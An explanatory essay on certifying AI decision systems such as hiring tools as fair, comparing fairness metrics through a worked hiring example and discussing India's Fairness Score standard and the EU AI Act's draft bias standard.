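# Certifying AI systems as fair, and the search for a shared measure of fairness

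## What it means to certify an AI system as fair

A fairness certificate is a written statement by an independent body that an AI system meets a published requirement for treating people acceptably. The systems in question rank job applicants, score borrowers or select benefit claims for fraud checks. Employers, banks and public agencies often buy these systems rather than build them, and few could test one on their own. A certificate gives them, and the people the system assesses, a reason to trust a tool they cannot inspect.

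A certificate that calls an AI system "fair" tells a reader almost nothing unless it also states by what measure the system is fair, to whom, and who checked. *Fairness in machine learning*, published by the US think tank Brookings, counts more than twenty statistical criteria besides the best-known ones and reports that the field has no agreed standard for deciding whether an algorithm is fair. Fairness also remains unclear as a legal term, according to Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer, who examine four EU laws that govern AI. Their abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026).

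It is just as unclear to whom a certified system is fair. Discrimination law forbids discrimination based on characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin, and people who share such a characteristic form a protected group. A tool can treat women and men alike and still treat older applicants badly. It can also pass separate tests for sex and ethnic origin but fail a test for women of one particular ethnic group. The company that built the tool often does the checking itself.

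### From requirement to certificate

The vocabulary of certification is older than AI. Its reference text, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), comes from the two international bodies that write standards for industry and electrical goods. It defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements, whether the maker, the buyer or an outsider does this. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general.

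That last allowance causes serious problems when the requirement is about fairness. "The tool shall not discriminate" is a specified requirement, and so is "the tool shall recommend men and women at rates no more than five percentage points apart". An assessor can check the second with a spreadsheet, but to check the first, the assessor must decide what counts as discrimination in numerical terms, a choice that whoever wrote the requirement avoided.

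In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) describe five layers that turn a general demand for fairness into something an assessor can check. A law requires AI systems to be fair, a standard defines what fairness requires, a procedure sets out how to test for it, software tools and metrics carry out the test, and a certifier vouches for the result. They found much more in place at the upper layers than at the lower ones. The EU's 2024 AI Act and the principles of bodies such as the OECD set general aims without detailed procedures or benchmarks for fairness, and few certification schemes for AI fairness are recognized worldwide.

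To certify a tool that screens job applications, for example, someone first has to choose a test method: which applicants' data to run through the tool, which groups to compare, and which metric to use. A metric is a formula that turns the system's outputs into a number about fairness. Someone also has to set a threshold, the value of the metric at which the system passes or fails. The threshold can't be derived from mathematics alone. A metric measures the gap between groups on a sliding scale, while the yes-or-no question of whether a system is fair is "essentially juridical", as the researcher Nikola Konstantinov says in *Finding the Fairness in AI*, published in Communications of the ACM.

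*Towards Fairness Certification in Artificial Intelligence* (Tommasi, Bucci and colleagues, 2021), an early joint proposal from the Politecnico di Torino and Italy's national metrology institute, listed four things a certifier would need but did not have. These were a declared bound on how far a system may depart from equality, a ranking of the fairness criteria (since a system can rarely meet them all), a limit on how much accuracy a provider may give up for fairness, and statistical tests with confidence ranges that count as safe.

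ISO/IEC distinguish three kinds of assessor. A first party provides the object being assessed or is itself the object. A second party, such as an employer testing a tool before buying it, has a user's interest in the object. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object. A consultancy that works on the provider's behalf and under its control counts as a first party, even if it is a separate company. Third parties can themselves be assessed for competence and impartiality, and a formal statement that they passed is called accreditation.

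Strictly speaking, only a third party's statement is a certificate. Its scope is the range of objects and characteristics it covers. It gives assurance but carries no legal guarantee of its own, so an employer that buys a certified hiring tool may still lose a discrimination case over it.

A certificate can also become outdated, so the certifier may repeat its checks at intervals, a practice known as surveillance. It may suspend or withdraw the certificate if the system no longer meets the requirements. For high-risk systems that need an outside assessor, the rules on the European Commission's *Article 44* page limit a certificate to four or five years, depending on the type of system, and allow renewal after a new assessment. A provider may retrain the model several times in that period, and even an unchanged model can produce different gaps between groups when the mix of applicants changes.

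### Standards, audits, declarations and labels

In everyday use these words run together, and companies gain from the blur.

A standard is a document that sets out requirements or guidance. It does not itself certify anything, and a company can usually ignore it. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and once the EU's Official Journal cites one, a company that follows it gains a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, lists only one such standard for AI so far, on quality management. The standard on bias is still a draft. Agarwal and Nene point out that ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard for managing AI inside an organisation, does not directly address fairness, so a company could be certified to it without anyone having measured its hiring tool for bias.

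An audit is the process of gathering information about an object and judging how far it meets requirements set beforehand. An audit can lead to a certificate, but the result may also be unfavourable, and the auditor may publish findings without a pass or fail verdict.

Much of what is called "self-certification" is a declaration, in which the maker vouches for its own product. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), researchers assessed their own system for reading emotions from faces against a catalogue of criteria from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The system reached 68.19% accuracy against a minimum of 60%, the gaps between demographic groups stayed within the limits, and the researchers concluded that it met the catalogue's requirements for fairness and reliability. They add that this differs from certification by an outside party. Nothing suggests that their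 numbers are wrong, but the same people built the system, ran the test and announced the result, so readers have only their word that a less favourable test would have come out the same way.

European law will rely on declarations for most of the relevant systems. The AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, and under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers assess their own tools without a notified body (an officially designated outside assessor). The provider is the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Parliament and Council amended the Act in 2026, but the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaces only the article's paragraph about AI in regulated products, so self-assessment for hiring tools remains. The duties start on 2 December 2027.

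The self-assessment is largely a review of documents. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, the provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks its design and development process. This produces no certificate, so nothing expires. Monitoring duties continue, but the provider must repeat the assessment only after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them in advance. A fairness certificate for a hiring tool in Europe would therefore be voluntary.

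Labels are for people who will not read the technical file. Brookings gives the example of the early Wi-Fi badge, which showed computer buyers that the manufacturer complied with the latest wireless standard. The badge worked because buyers understood that compliance meant the laptop would connect. A "fair AI" badge has no such plain meaning unless the scheme's owner has settled the metric and the threshold, and a badge is too small to print them on. Buyers also cannot tell from the badge whether it rests on a third party's certificate or only on the maker's word.

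### What a certificate can cover

ISO/IEC allow almost anything to be assessed, including products, processes, data, people and organisations. For AI, the value of a pass depends on what is assessed.

A certifier could start by checking whether the dataset has enough records from each group and whether those records are sound. Clean data help, but they do not fully determine how the finished model behaves, partly because most developers now start from a model that someone else trained on other data. Tommasi and colleagues wanted a separate fairness screening for those inherited models.

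A certificate for a model covers the trained program on a given set of test data, but not how the deployer uses it. Many hiring models, for example, produce a score, and the employer decides how high a score earns an interview. Moving that cut-off changes how many good candidates the tool misses and how many weak ones it lets through, and the size of both changes may differ between groups. A certified model can therefore become an unfair system if an employer uses a different cut-off. To certify the deployed system, the certifier has to examine the model together with its cut-off, its real applicants and the recruiters who act on its output, and the certificate then applies only to that employer.

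The certifier can also examine a process instead of the system's outputs, checking whether the provider looked for bias, recorded what it found and acted on it. Or it can examine how a whole organisation manages AI. Some schemes certify individual professionals. A certificate for an organisation or a professional covers every product the company makes or every project the person works on, but it is also the type least directly connected to decisions about individual applicants.

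### One hiring tool and its metrics

The simplest approach to fairness is to remove protected characteristics, such as sex and ethnic origin, from the data a tool uses, but this is not enough to prevent discrimination. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a model can infer these characteristics from other features of a person's record. Certifiers therefore have to compare outcomes across groups.

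Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from group A, where 50 applicants are qualified for the job, and 100 from group B, where 20 are. A screening tool recommends 45 people from A, of whom 40 are qualified, and 24 from B, of whom 16 are. In each group, the tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones. The numbers of applicants and these two rates come from Napolitano (2026), *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*. Napolitano offers the rates as alternative targets, but the tool in this example meets both.

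| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified (base rate) | 50 (50%) | 20 (20%) |
| Recommended (selection rate) | 45 (45%) | 24 (24%) |
| Qualified and recommended | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and recommended | 5 | 8 |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 5 of 50 = 10% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| Qualified among those recommended | 40 of 45 = 89% | 16 of 24 = 67% |

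The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the quality the tool is meant to predict. The selection rate is the share that receives the favourable decision.

A certifier could first check the tool's mistakes. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool recommends, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it recommends. *Equalised odds*, the metric that Hardt and colleagues proposed, requires both rates to be equal across groups. The tool passes because both are. It also passes *equal opportunity*, their looser version, which requires only equal true positive rates. The tool recommends four in five qualified applicants from each group, so a certifier can approve it if fairness means giving qualified applicants the same chance.

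*Demographic parity* requires equal selection rates. The tool fails this test because it recommends 45% of group A and 24% of group B. Its impact ratio, the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.53, far below the 0.8 threshold in a well-known American rule of thumb.

*Predictive parity* requires that among the people whom the tool recommends, the same share be qualified in each group. That share is 89% in group A and 67% in group B, so the tool fails again. A recruiter would notice that one in three recommended candidates from B is unsuitable, against one in nine from A, and over time may start to discount B's candidates, including the good ones. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) reports that some authors also demand that the qualified share be equal among the rejected. There the tool is wrong more often about A, since 10 of the 55 rejected applicants from A were qualified (18%), against only 4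 of the 76 from B (5%). For tools that output a probability, the related requirement is *calibration*. In every group, for example, 70% of the people to whom the tool gives a 70% chance of being qualified should be qualified.

The same outputs from this tool are therefore fair by equalised odds and unfair by two other respectable metrics. Improving the tool would not resolve this unless it became perfect. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that, with base rates this far apart, an imperfect tool cannot equalise both its error rates and its predictive values. A provider who may choose the metric after seeing the results can get this tool certified as fair. A certifier who compared only overall accuracy, as the emotion-recognition researchers did, would find the tool right about 85 applicants in group A and 88 in group B, and might conclude that it did not disadvantage group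 B.

Equalised odds can seem to be the right metric and the others confused, and Hardt and colleagues come close to saying so about demographic parity. A tool could satisfy demographic parity by recommending well-qualified people from A and picking at random from B, as long as it selected the same percentage of each group. A perfect tool would fail this test, because it would recommend exactly the 50 qualified applicants from A and the 20 from B. To raise B's selection rate to 45%, the employer would have to accept at least 25 unqualified recommendations, since B has only 20 qualified applicants.

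But all of this assumes that the records correctly show who is qualified. In Napolitano's version of the example, one group has faced discrimination for years and so appears less often among the successful hires in the tool's training data. If past managers passed over good people from B, or rated them harshly once hired, the figure of 20 partly reflects that treatment, and equalised odds measures how closely the tool reproduces it. Demographic parity does not use the figure, which Hardt and colleagues consider a weakness, though anyone who distrusts the records would consider it an advantage. Statistics of this kind cannot settle the matter. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations with different causes, and different intuitive claims to fairness, can produce identical numbers for group, outcome and prediction.

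The pass on equalised odds is also based on a small sample. Group B has only 20 qualified applicants, so each one changes its true positive rate by five percentage points. Had the tool missed one more, the rate would have been 75%, and whether the tool passed would depend on the tolerance. A conventional 95% confidence interval around 16 out of 20 runs from about 58% to 92%, so a tool that looks exactly equal might be a good deal worse for B, or better.

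All these metrics compare averages rather than the treatment of individual applicants. *Individual fairness* requires that people who are alike in the relevant respects get similar decisions. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) defines this precisely. Someone first defines a distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y for the task at hand, from 0 for people who should count as the same to 1 for people with nothing relevant in common. The tool then gives each person a probability of a favourable decision, and any two people's probabilities may differ by no more than the distance between them (|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)). Two applicants at distance 0.1 might get probabilities of 0.60 and 0.65, but not 0.60 and 0.80. A hard cut-off breaks the rule whenever it separates two people who are nearly alike, so Dwork and colleagues worked with tools that decide partly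 by chance. The larger difficulty is choosing the distance. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) works through a hiring sample in which the distance depends partly on the gap in job experience, as a fraction of the largest gap in the data. This is a reasonable start, but it assumes that years in work measure merit, which a parent returning after a long break could dispute. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they called justifying access to such a distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

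### Four positions

If a certificate needs a measure of fairness and the measures disagree, there are roughly four possible responses. Some engineers and standards writers, notably in India, would combine several metrics into a single fairness score and certify every system that reaches a pass mark. Europe's standard on bias, as drafted, would have the provider choose a metric for each risk, justify it and set the tolerances before testing. A certificate would then cover both the reasoned choice of metric and the result of the test based on it. A third response takes the requirement from human rights law, above all from the ban on indirect discrimination, and treats metrics as evidence of whether a system meets it. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. The fourth response is to give up the idea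 that anyone can measure fairness, and therefore to give up on certifying it.

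## The case for one fairness score with a pass mark

An employer comparing two screening tools, one certified for equalised odds and the other for demographic parity, cannot tell from the certificates which treats applicants better. This benefits developers, who can pick the metric on which their tool scores best. *Standardizing fairness-evaluation procedures*, a paper about credit checks for small personal loans, describes how auditors also find it hard to reach a consistent judgement, because there are many indicators and no agreed criteria for choosing among them.

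The remedy, on this view, is to fix one formula in advance, apply it to every system and publish the pass mark. *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* (2022) argues that comparing models requires both a universal rating metric, separate from the metrics developers use while building a system, and auditors from outside the development team. Buyers could then rank tools by score without calculating the scores themselves, and a provider with a bad result could not switch to a more favourable metric.

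### How the Fairness Score works

Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, turned this idea into a formula and a procedure. Avinash Agarwal works at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of India's Department of Telecommunications. TEC later adopted the method in a national standard.

The score starts from five metrics for each protected attribute, such as sex. Two describe the training data: the difference between two groups' shares of favourable outcomes, and the ratio of those shares. The other three describe the trained system's results on test data: the gap between the groups' true positive rates, the gap between their false positive rates, and the average of those two gaps. The ideal value is 1 for the ratio and 0 for the other four metrics.

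The Bias Index (BI) expresses how far the metrics for one attribute lie from their ideals. The certifier subtracts each ideal value M′ from the measured value M, squares the results, averages them over the n metrics and takes the square root:

BI = √( [(M₁ − M₁′)² + … + (Mₙ − Mₙ′)²] / n )

The Fairness Score (FS) combines the indices of all m protected attributes in the same way and subtracts the result from 1:

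FS = 1 − √( [BI₁² + … + BIₘ²] / m )

A system with no measured gaps scores 1. Agarwal and colleagues treat a system as fair if it scores 0.9 or more, and as unbiased for a given attribute if its Bias Index for that attribute is 0.1 or less.

Suppose the hiring tool's training data have the same base rates as its applicants, 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The difference is −0.30, and the ratio is 0.40, which is 0.60 short of its ideal of 1. The three output metrics are zero because the tool has equal error rates in both groups. The squares are 0.09, 0.36, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.09, so the Bias Index is 0.30 and the score is 0.70, which clearly fails.

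A tool that recommended every qualified applicant and nobody else would also score 0.70, because its output gaps would also be zero and the figures in the training data would still be 50% and 20%. So improving the tool's accuracy cannot raise the score. Someone who distrusts the records may think this is right, but the provider can pass only by changing the data.

The operating procedure has twelve steps. The certifier lists the protected attributes, decides which group in each is privileged, and sets a tolerance band (±10% in the paper). The certifier then checks the training data, runs the trained system on test data, checks whether each metric falls within the band, calculates the indices and the score, and decides whether to issue a certificate. Agarwal and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure periodically, because a system that keeps learning can pick up new biases.

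They also allow for developers who refuse to share their training data. The certifier then skips the first two metrics, uses a test set that is close to unbiased, and notes the omission on the certificate. For the hiring tool, this leaves three metrics that are all zero, and the score rises from 0.70 to a perfect 1.00. Other choices within the procedure also move the score a long way:

| How the certifier scores the hiring tool | Fairness Score | Pass mark of 0.9 |
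|---|---|---|
| Five metrics, group A privileged | 0.70 | Fail |
| Five metrics, group B privileged | 0.32 | Fail |
| Three output metrics, training data withheld | 1.00 | Pass |
| Five metrics, plus eight other attributes with no gaps | 0.90 | Pass |

Swapping the privileged group turns the ratio of 0.40 into 2.50, which is much further from 1. Adding attributes on which the tool shows no gap makes an existing gap count for less in the score. The separate Bias Index would then still be 0.30, so a buyer would notice the problem in the full results but not from the score alone. Agarwal and colleagues ask who should decide which attributes count as protected, and warn that the choice of privileged groups could be manipulated to get a favourable result.

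They tested the method in seven runs on three public datasets and concluded that it correctly identifies bias, but the results were more mixed. On US census data from 1994, used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the model scored 0.65. Balancing the data by marital status raised this to 0.89, while balancing by race left it at 0.65. On a health insurance dataset, they found no significant bias between men and women, but the score was 0.888, just under their own pass mark. The ratio between the two groups' shares of favourable outcomes pulled the score down. The shares differed by only 3.4 percentage points, but because both were small, one was only 75% of the other.

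The only pass came from German credit data after balancing by sex, which raised the score from 0.896 to 0.914. Yet the gap in false positive rates grew from 13 to 17 percentage points, well outside the tolerance band, and the gap in true positive rates grew from 7 to 9 points and changed direction. The score rose because balancing brought the two training-data metrics to their ideal values. The dataset has only 1,000 records, so some of these changes may be noise. A certifier using only the score would still have failed the model trained on the original data and passed the one trained on balanced data, whose decisions were, if anything, less equal.

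### India's national standard

TEC gave the idea official backing. Digital Policy Alert records that its 2022 consultation aimed at a voluntary fairness assessment, and OpenGov Asia reports that TEC released the final standard on 7 July 2023. Companies and public bodies can use it to assess themselves or have an independent auditor apply it.

Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, describe the assessment's three steps. A questionnaire first sorts the system into high, medium or low risk of bias. The assessor then selects metrics and thresholds that suit the system's use. Finally, the assessor tests the system under various scenarios and calculates the Bias Indices and the Fairness Score. A Fairness Score near 1 indicates little bias.

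The second step weakens the main argument for having a score. If assessors may choose the metrics, two hiring tools can both be rated 0.92 from different measurements, and the buyer still has no common measure for comparing them. Agarwal and colleagues argued in 2022 that the Fairness Score could compare systems even when the metrics differed, but the hiring tool's scores of 0.70 and 1.00 are evidence against this.

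India's technology industry association, nasscom, suggested a way to narrow the choice. Its comments on the draft welcomed uniform metrics but pointed out that fairness varies with the sector and the use, and asked TEC to test the standard with each sector's regulators (nasscom, 2023). Using one fixed scoring method for hiring tools and another for credit models would sacrifice very little useful comparison, since nobody has to choose between a hiring tool and a credit model. Nasscom also suggested labelling products based on their scores to inform users.

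The standard covers only supervised models for tabular data, meaning models trained on labelled records in rows and columns. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, two of whom work at TEC, proposed extending it to images, free text and large language models. Many of the tests they suggest for language models, such as checking whether a model associates certain professions with men, do not measure a gap in selection rates or error rates, so it is unclear how their results would fit into the same formula. Agarwal and Nene report that TEC has been using the standard as a template for another on robustness.

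Putting the standard to use has taken longer. TEC signed an agreement with the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi in November 2023, and later one with Amrita University, to develop assessment tools and a certification framework. In *Nishpaksh*, Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026) presented the resulting open-source tool, the first in India to follow the standard. They wrote that practical tools for the standard "remain largely absent", so few assessors had probably applied it by then.

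Their own test was a demonstration on research data from COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. It also exposes a flaw in how they calculate the score. The original Bias Index measures the distance from ideal values, but Prakash and colleagues measure it from a baseline model that they trained to satisfy demographic parity and regard as fair. In their figures, this baseline has a gap in selection rates of 0.187, against 0.106 for a model they built to be racially biased, and its gap in true positive rates is also more than twice as large. The baseline's Bias Index would be 0.38 and the biased model's 0.18 if both were measured from the ideal values over the five metrics they tabulate. This small change to the formula reverses the order, because the baseline gets a perfect 0 by definition when it is measured against itself, while the biased model gets about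 0.20.

### A declared tolerance

The 2021 proposal from Politecnico di Torino and Italy's measurement standards institute does not use a composite score. For demographic parity, Tommasi and colleagues wanted a bound, ε, to be declared, and a tool passes if the difference in selection rates between groups is smaller than ε. If ε is 0.05, the hiring tool fails because its gap is 0.21. The criteria are ranked instead of averaged, and a certifier could also leave some out.

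They add safeguards that a one-off score lacks. Certifiers would recommend methods for repairing biased data, and the amount of repair needed would indicate how far the data were from acceptable. After approval, someone would record the system's behaviour over time, and stress tests would show how it performs under unfamiliar conditions.

Tolerances and confidence ranges are familiar from physical measurement, where two laboratories that disagree about a length can check their instruments against the same definition of the metre. Auditors have no such shared definition of fairness, so two who disagree about the hiring tool may both have measured correctly. Standards bodies can settle how to carry out each calculation without deciding what fairness means. The engineering association IEEE (2025) has done some of this in a standard that sets out various fairness metrics, how to calculate them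 and how to set up the tests.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold in this area, the four-fifths rule, is decades older than any of these proposals. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US government issued in 1978 for hiring tests and other selection methods. Under the rule, a selection procedure has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate of the group selected most often. The hiring tool fails this test because its impact ratio is 0.53 (24/45).

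The rule shows that a simple number can be useful. An employer can apply it with a pocket calculator and without data on who was qualified, and everyone knows the pass mark beforehand. New York City's audit law for hiring tools still uses impact ratios, though it sets no pass mark. Agarwal and colleagues cite the rule as a precedent for their tolerance band, although a ratio of 0.8 would fall outside that band.

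The guidelines offered the 0.8 threshold as a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies, not as a definition of discrimination. A smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not count if it was based on small numbers. A certificate that uses 0.8 as a pass mark leaves out these qualifications.

Chance differences matter most for small employers. If a tool selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the impact ratio is 0.6 and the tool fails. If it selects one more woman, the ratio is 0.8 and it passes. Yet a tool that picked eight of the twenty applicants at random would produce a split of five to three or wider, in either direction, about 65% of the time. With large numbers, a tool can pass despite a real disparity. One that selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women passes at 0.82, although chance could hardly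 explain a shortfall of 900 women.

A better rule would take the sample size into account. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) sets out an audit protocol in which the auditor fixes the criterion and the margin before looking at the data, and the model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. This puts the burden of proof on the provider, since a small sample produces an interval too wide to pass. The hiring tool's true positive rates are equal, but with 50 qualified applicants in one group and 20 in the other, a conventional 95% interval for the gap runs from about −21 to +21 percentage points. With a margin of ten points, the tool would not pass even on its best metric. It would need about 120 qualified applicants in each group, and many employers will never have that many for one job.

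### What the averaging decides

Suppose two tools each have three measured gaps. The first has gaps of 0, 0 and 0.30, and the second has gaps of 0.10 on all three. Both have a mean of 0.10, so they are equally fair under a score based on the plain mean. The people affected may disagree, especially if the 0.30 gap is in the share of qualified applicants the tool misses.

The Fairness Score squares the gaps before averaging them, instead of taking the plain mean. This gives extra weight to large gaps, so the first tool scores 0.83 and fails while the second scores 0.90 and just passes. A certifier who looked only at the worst gap would separate them further, at 0.30 against 0.10. Each of these rules reflects a judgement about whether one serious disadvantage is worse than several mild ones, so none is neutral. Counting every metric equally, as the Fairness Score does, is also a choice, because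 two of its five metrics come from the same pair of shares and another is the average of two others. In the hiring example, the ratio alone accounts for 80% of the sum of the squared gaps.

Some assessors do not combine results into a single score. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. Good results on other rights therefore cannot hide a serious harm to one. However, the method provides no overall ranking of two systems with different profiles, which is what buyers wanted from a score.

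Defenders of scoring reasonably reply that someone will weigh the gaps against each other anyway. An auditor who looks at several metrics and declares a tool acceptable has also decided how much each one matters, but outsiders can't see those weights. If the weights are published, people can contest them. A women's organisation, for example, could show that the formula lets a tool overlook qualified women as long as it does well on other attributes, and propose a different weight. Other schemes also weight and aggregate indicators. For example, the *AI Trust Standard & Label*, a specification from the German technology association VDE that the OECD lists in its catalogue of AI tools, rates products from A to G.

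The reply works only if the published formula specifies everything that affects the result, including the metrics, the groups, the reference values and what happens when a developer withholds data. The Indian standard lets the assessor choose the metrics, so critics of a particular rating may have no fixed weighting to contest. Publishing the separate gaps beside the score would let buyers who disagreed with the weights apply different ones.

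## The case for certifying a justified choice of metric

Errors do different harm in different settings. A hiring tool does most damage when it overlooks people who could have done the job, so a tester should compare true positive rates across groups. A tool that selects benefit claims for fraud checks mainly harms the honest claimants it flags, so the tester should compare false positive rates instead. A bank that prices loans by the predicted chance of default needs a 10% risk to mean the same thing in every group. A single formula that weighs all these errors alike will sometimes measure the wrong thing.

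On this view, the provider should choose the metric that fits the harm, explain the choice, and fix the pass mark in advance. The certifier then checks the reasons, the testing and the result. This approach gives up the ranking of systems that a single score is meant to provide, because two certified hiring tools may have passed quite different tests. A buyer who can read the reasons will at least know that. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, call concerns about bias highly contextual and expect that standards writers would need to write a great deal to help providers across so many uses of AI. A standard can be much shorter if it sets out how to choose a metric instead of choosing one for every use.

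### What the European draft requires

The main attempt to write down such a procedure is prEN 18283, a draft European standard that opened for public comment in October 2026. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, is preparing it to support the AI Act. *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, describes the draft as covering bias in any data used to build or assess a system and bias that comes from the design of the algorithm.

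According to Napolitano, the provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting with the categories in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. That article forbids discrimination on any ground "such as" sex, race, colour, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, religion or belief, political or other opinion, membership of a national minority, property, birth, disability, age or sexual orientation. The words "such as" leave the list open, but most test data cannot cover even the grounds it names. An employer may know its applicants' sex and age but will seldom know their religion, and hardly ever their sexual orientation.

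The provider then chooses a metric for each risk and justifies it. One system can therefore have several metrics, and according to the draft, no provider can optimise them all at once. Before testing, the provider also sets its error tolerances, meaning the largest gaps it will accept. This order is meant to stop a provider from seeing the results and then picking a metric that makes its system look good.

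All of this goes into a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation that the AI Act requires. The draft puts the burden of proof on the provider, who has to show that the system is acceptable and cannot rely on a lack of evidence against it.

The draft requires providers to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. Suppose the hiring tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants from each group, as before, and recruiters interview everyone it recommends from group A but only every other person it recommends from group B. A qualified applicant then has an 80% chance of an interview in group A and a 40% chance in group B. The mandatory tests would not reveal this difference, because the tool still recommends the same share of qualified applicants from each group. The leniency is reasonable, since a provider that sells to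 hundreds of employers does not control their recruiters, but it means someone else has to test the outcomes, most obviously the employer.

The official scope also says, oddly, that the document includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Taken alone, this phrase would let a company exclude any gap it is happy with, because such a gap is not unwanted. But the word "includes" means the document may cover other kinds of bias too, and starting from the Charter also suggests a broader scope. In any case, a company's specification cannot change what discrimination law forbids. Still, a certifier who has to apply the standard would want clearer wording.

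### A bias profile for the hiring tool

Suppose groups A and B differ in ethnic origin. The provider could fill in its profile in at least two ways, depending on how much it trusts its records of who is qualified.

| Entry in the profile | Provider that trusts its records | Provider that doubts its records |
|---|---|---|
| Group at risk | Group B (ethnic origin) | Group B (ethnic origin) |
| Risk | The tool overlooks qualified applicants from B | The tool repeats past managers' bias against B |
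| Metric | Gap in true positive rates | Impact ratio |
| Reason | "Qualified" means a good mark in a work test that assessors graded without seeing names | "Qualified" means a good rating from past managers, who may have been biased |
| Tolerance | At most 10 percentage points | At least 0.8 |
| Output test | 80% against 80%, a gap of 0 | 24% against 45%, a ratio of 0.53 |
| Result | Within tolerance, on a small sample | Fail |

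The software and the applicants are the same in both columns. The providers disagree about a claim concerning the records, which a certifier can investigate. The certifier can check whether the assessors really graded the work tests without names, and whether the people from B who were hired despite low ratings did the job as badly as the ratings predicted. The best thing about this approach is that it turns part of a dispute about values into questions of fact.

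A certifier who establishes that the records are sound settles only part of the dispute, because someone may still think an employer should make up for unequal schooling.

The left-hand column is not a clear pass either. If the burden of proof is statistical, there are too few qualified applicants to show that the tool's gap is within ten points. A five-point tolerance would require about 490 qualified applicants in each group, because halving the tolerance quadruples the required sample.

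A careful provider would list both risks, and probably a third, that recruiters learn to discount B's candidates because fewer of those recommended are qualified. No imperfect tool can equalise both its error rates and its predictive values at these base rates, so none could meet very strict tolerances on both. The provider has to loosen one tolerance and defend the decision. This tool's gap of 22 points in predictive values would fall within a tolerance of 25, but whether that tolerance is reasonable depends on the reasons given for it.

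Fixing the tolerances before the official test also offers limited protection, because developers test a model constantly while they build it and may already know which tolerances it will meet. A certifier would therefore want to see dated versions of the profile and to use test data that the developers had never seen.

Separate bias profiles may also fail to show whether a whole system is fair. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes a hiring system in which a CV parser ignores protected characteristics, a ranking algorithm is designed for demographic parity, and the employer's cut-off satisfies the four-fifths rule. Each part appears compliant, but the combined system discriminates. The paper recommends documenting which metric each component uses and auditing the whole system before deployment and after updates. Bias profiles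 would provide this documentation, but someone would still have to take responsibility for the whole system.

### How the profile fits into the AI Act

The legal basis is Article 10 of the AI Act. In the text Mishcon de Reya reproduces, providers of high-risk systems must examine their datasets for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination. They must also address their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. This second duty attracts less attention, but it covers the point on which the two profiles above differ, which is whether the "qualified" column measures ability or managers' opinions of it.

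*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor its 2026 amendment specifies how to measure bias. The choice is left to providers, standards and ultimately the interpretation of EU non-discrimination law.

The Commission left much of the problem to CEN and CENELEC. In its 2023 request, which Davis and Schmidt quote, it asked for procedures to detect and address biases and the "potential for proxy discrimination", where a neutral-looking feature such as a postcode stands in for a protected characteristic. The standards had to reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art, but Davis and Schmidt object that the state of the art on bias is far from settled.

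The committee still had no working draft on bias at the end of 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. Commission officials blamed delays across the AI standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Partly because the standards were late, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit, welfare and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

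The Official Journal cited the quality management standard on 14 October 2026, almost nine months after its public comment period closed on 22 January. If comments on the bias draft also close in January and the remaining steps take as long, providers will have a finished standard about seven weeks before they must comply.

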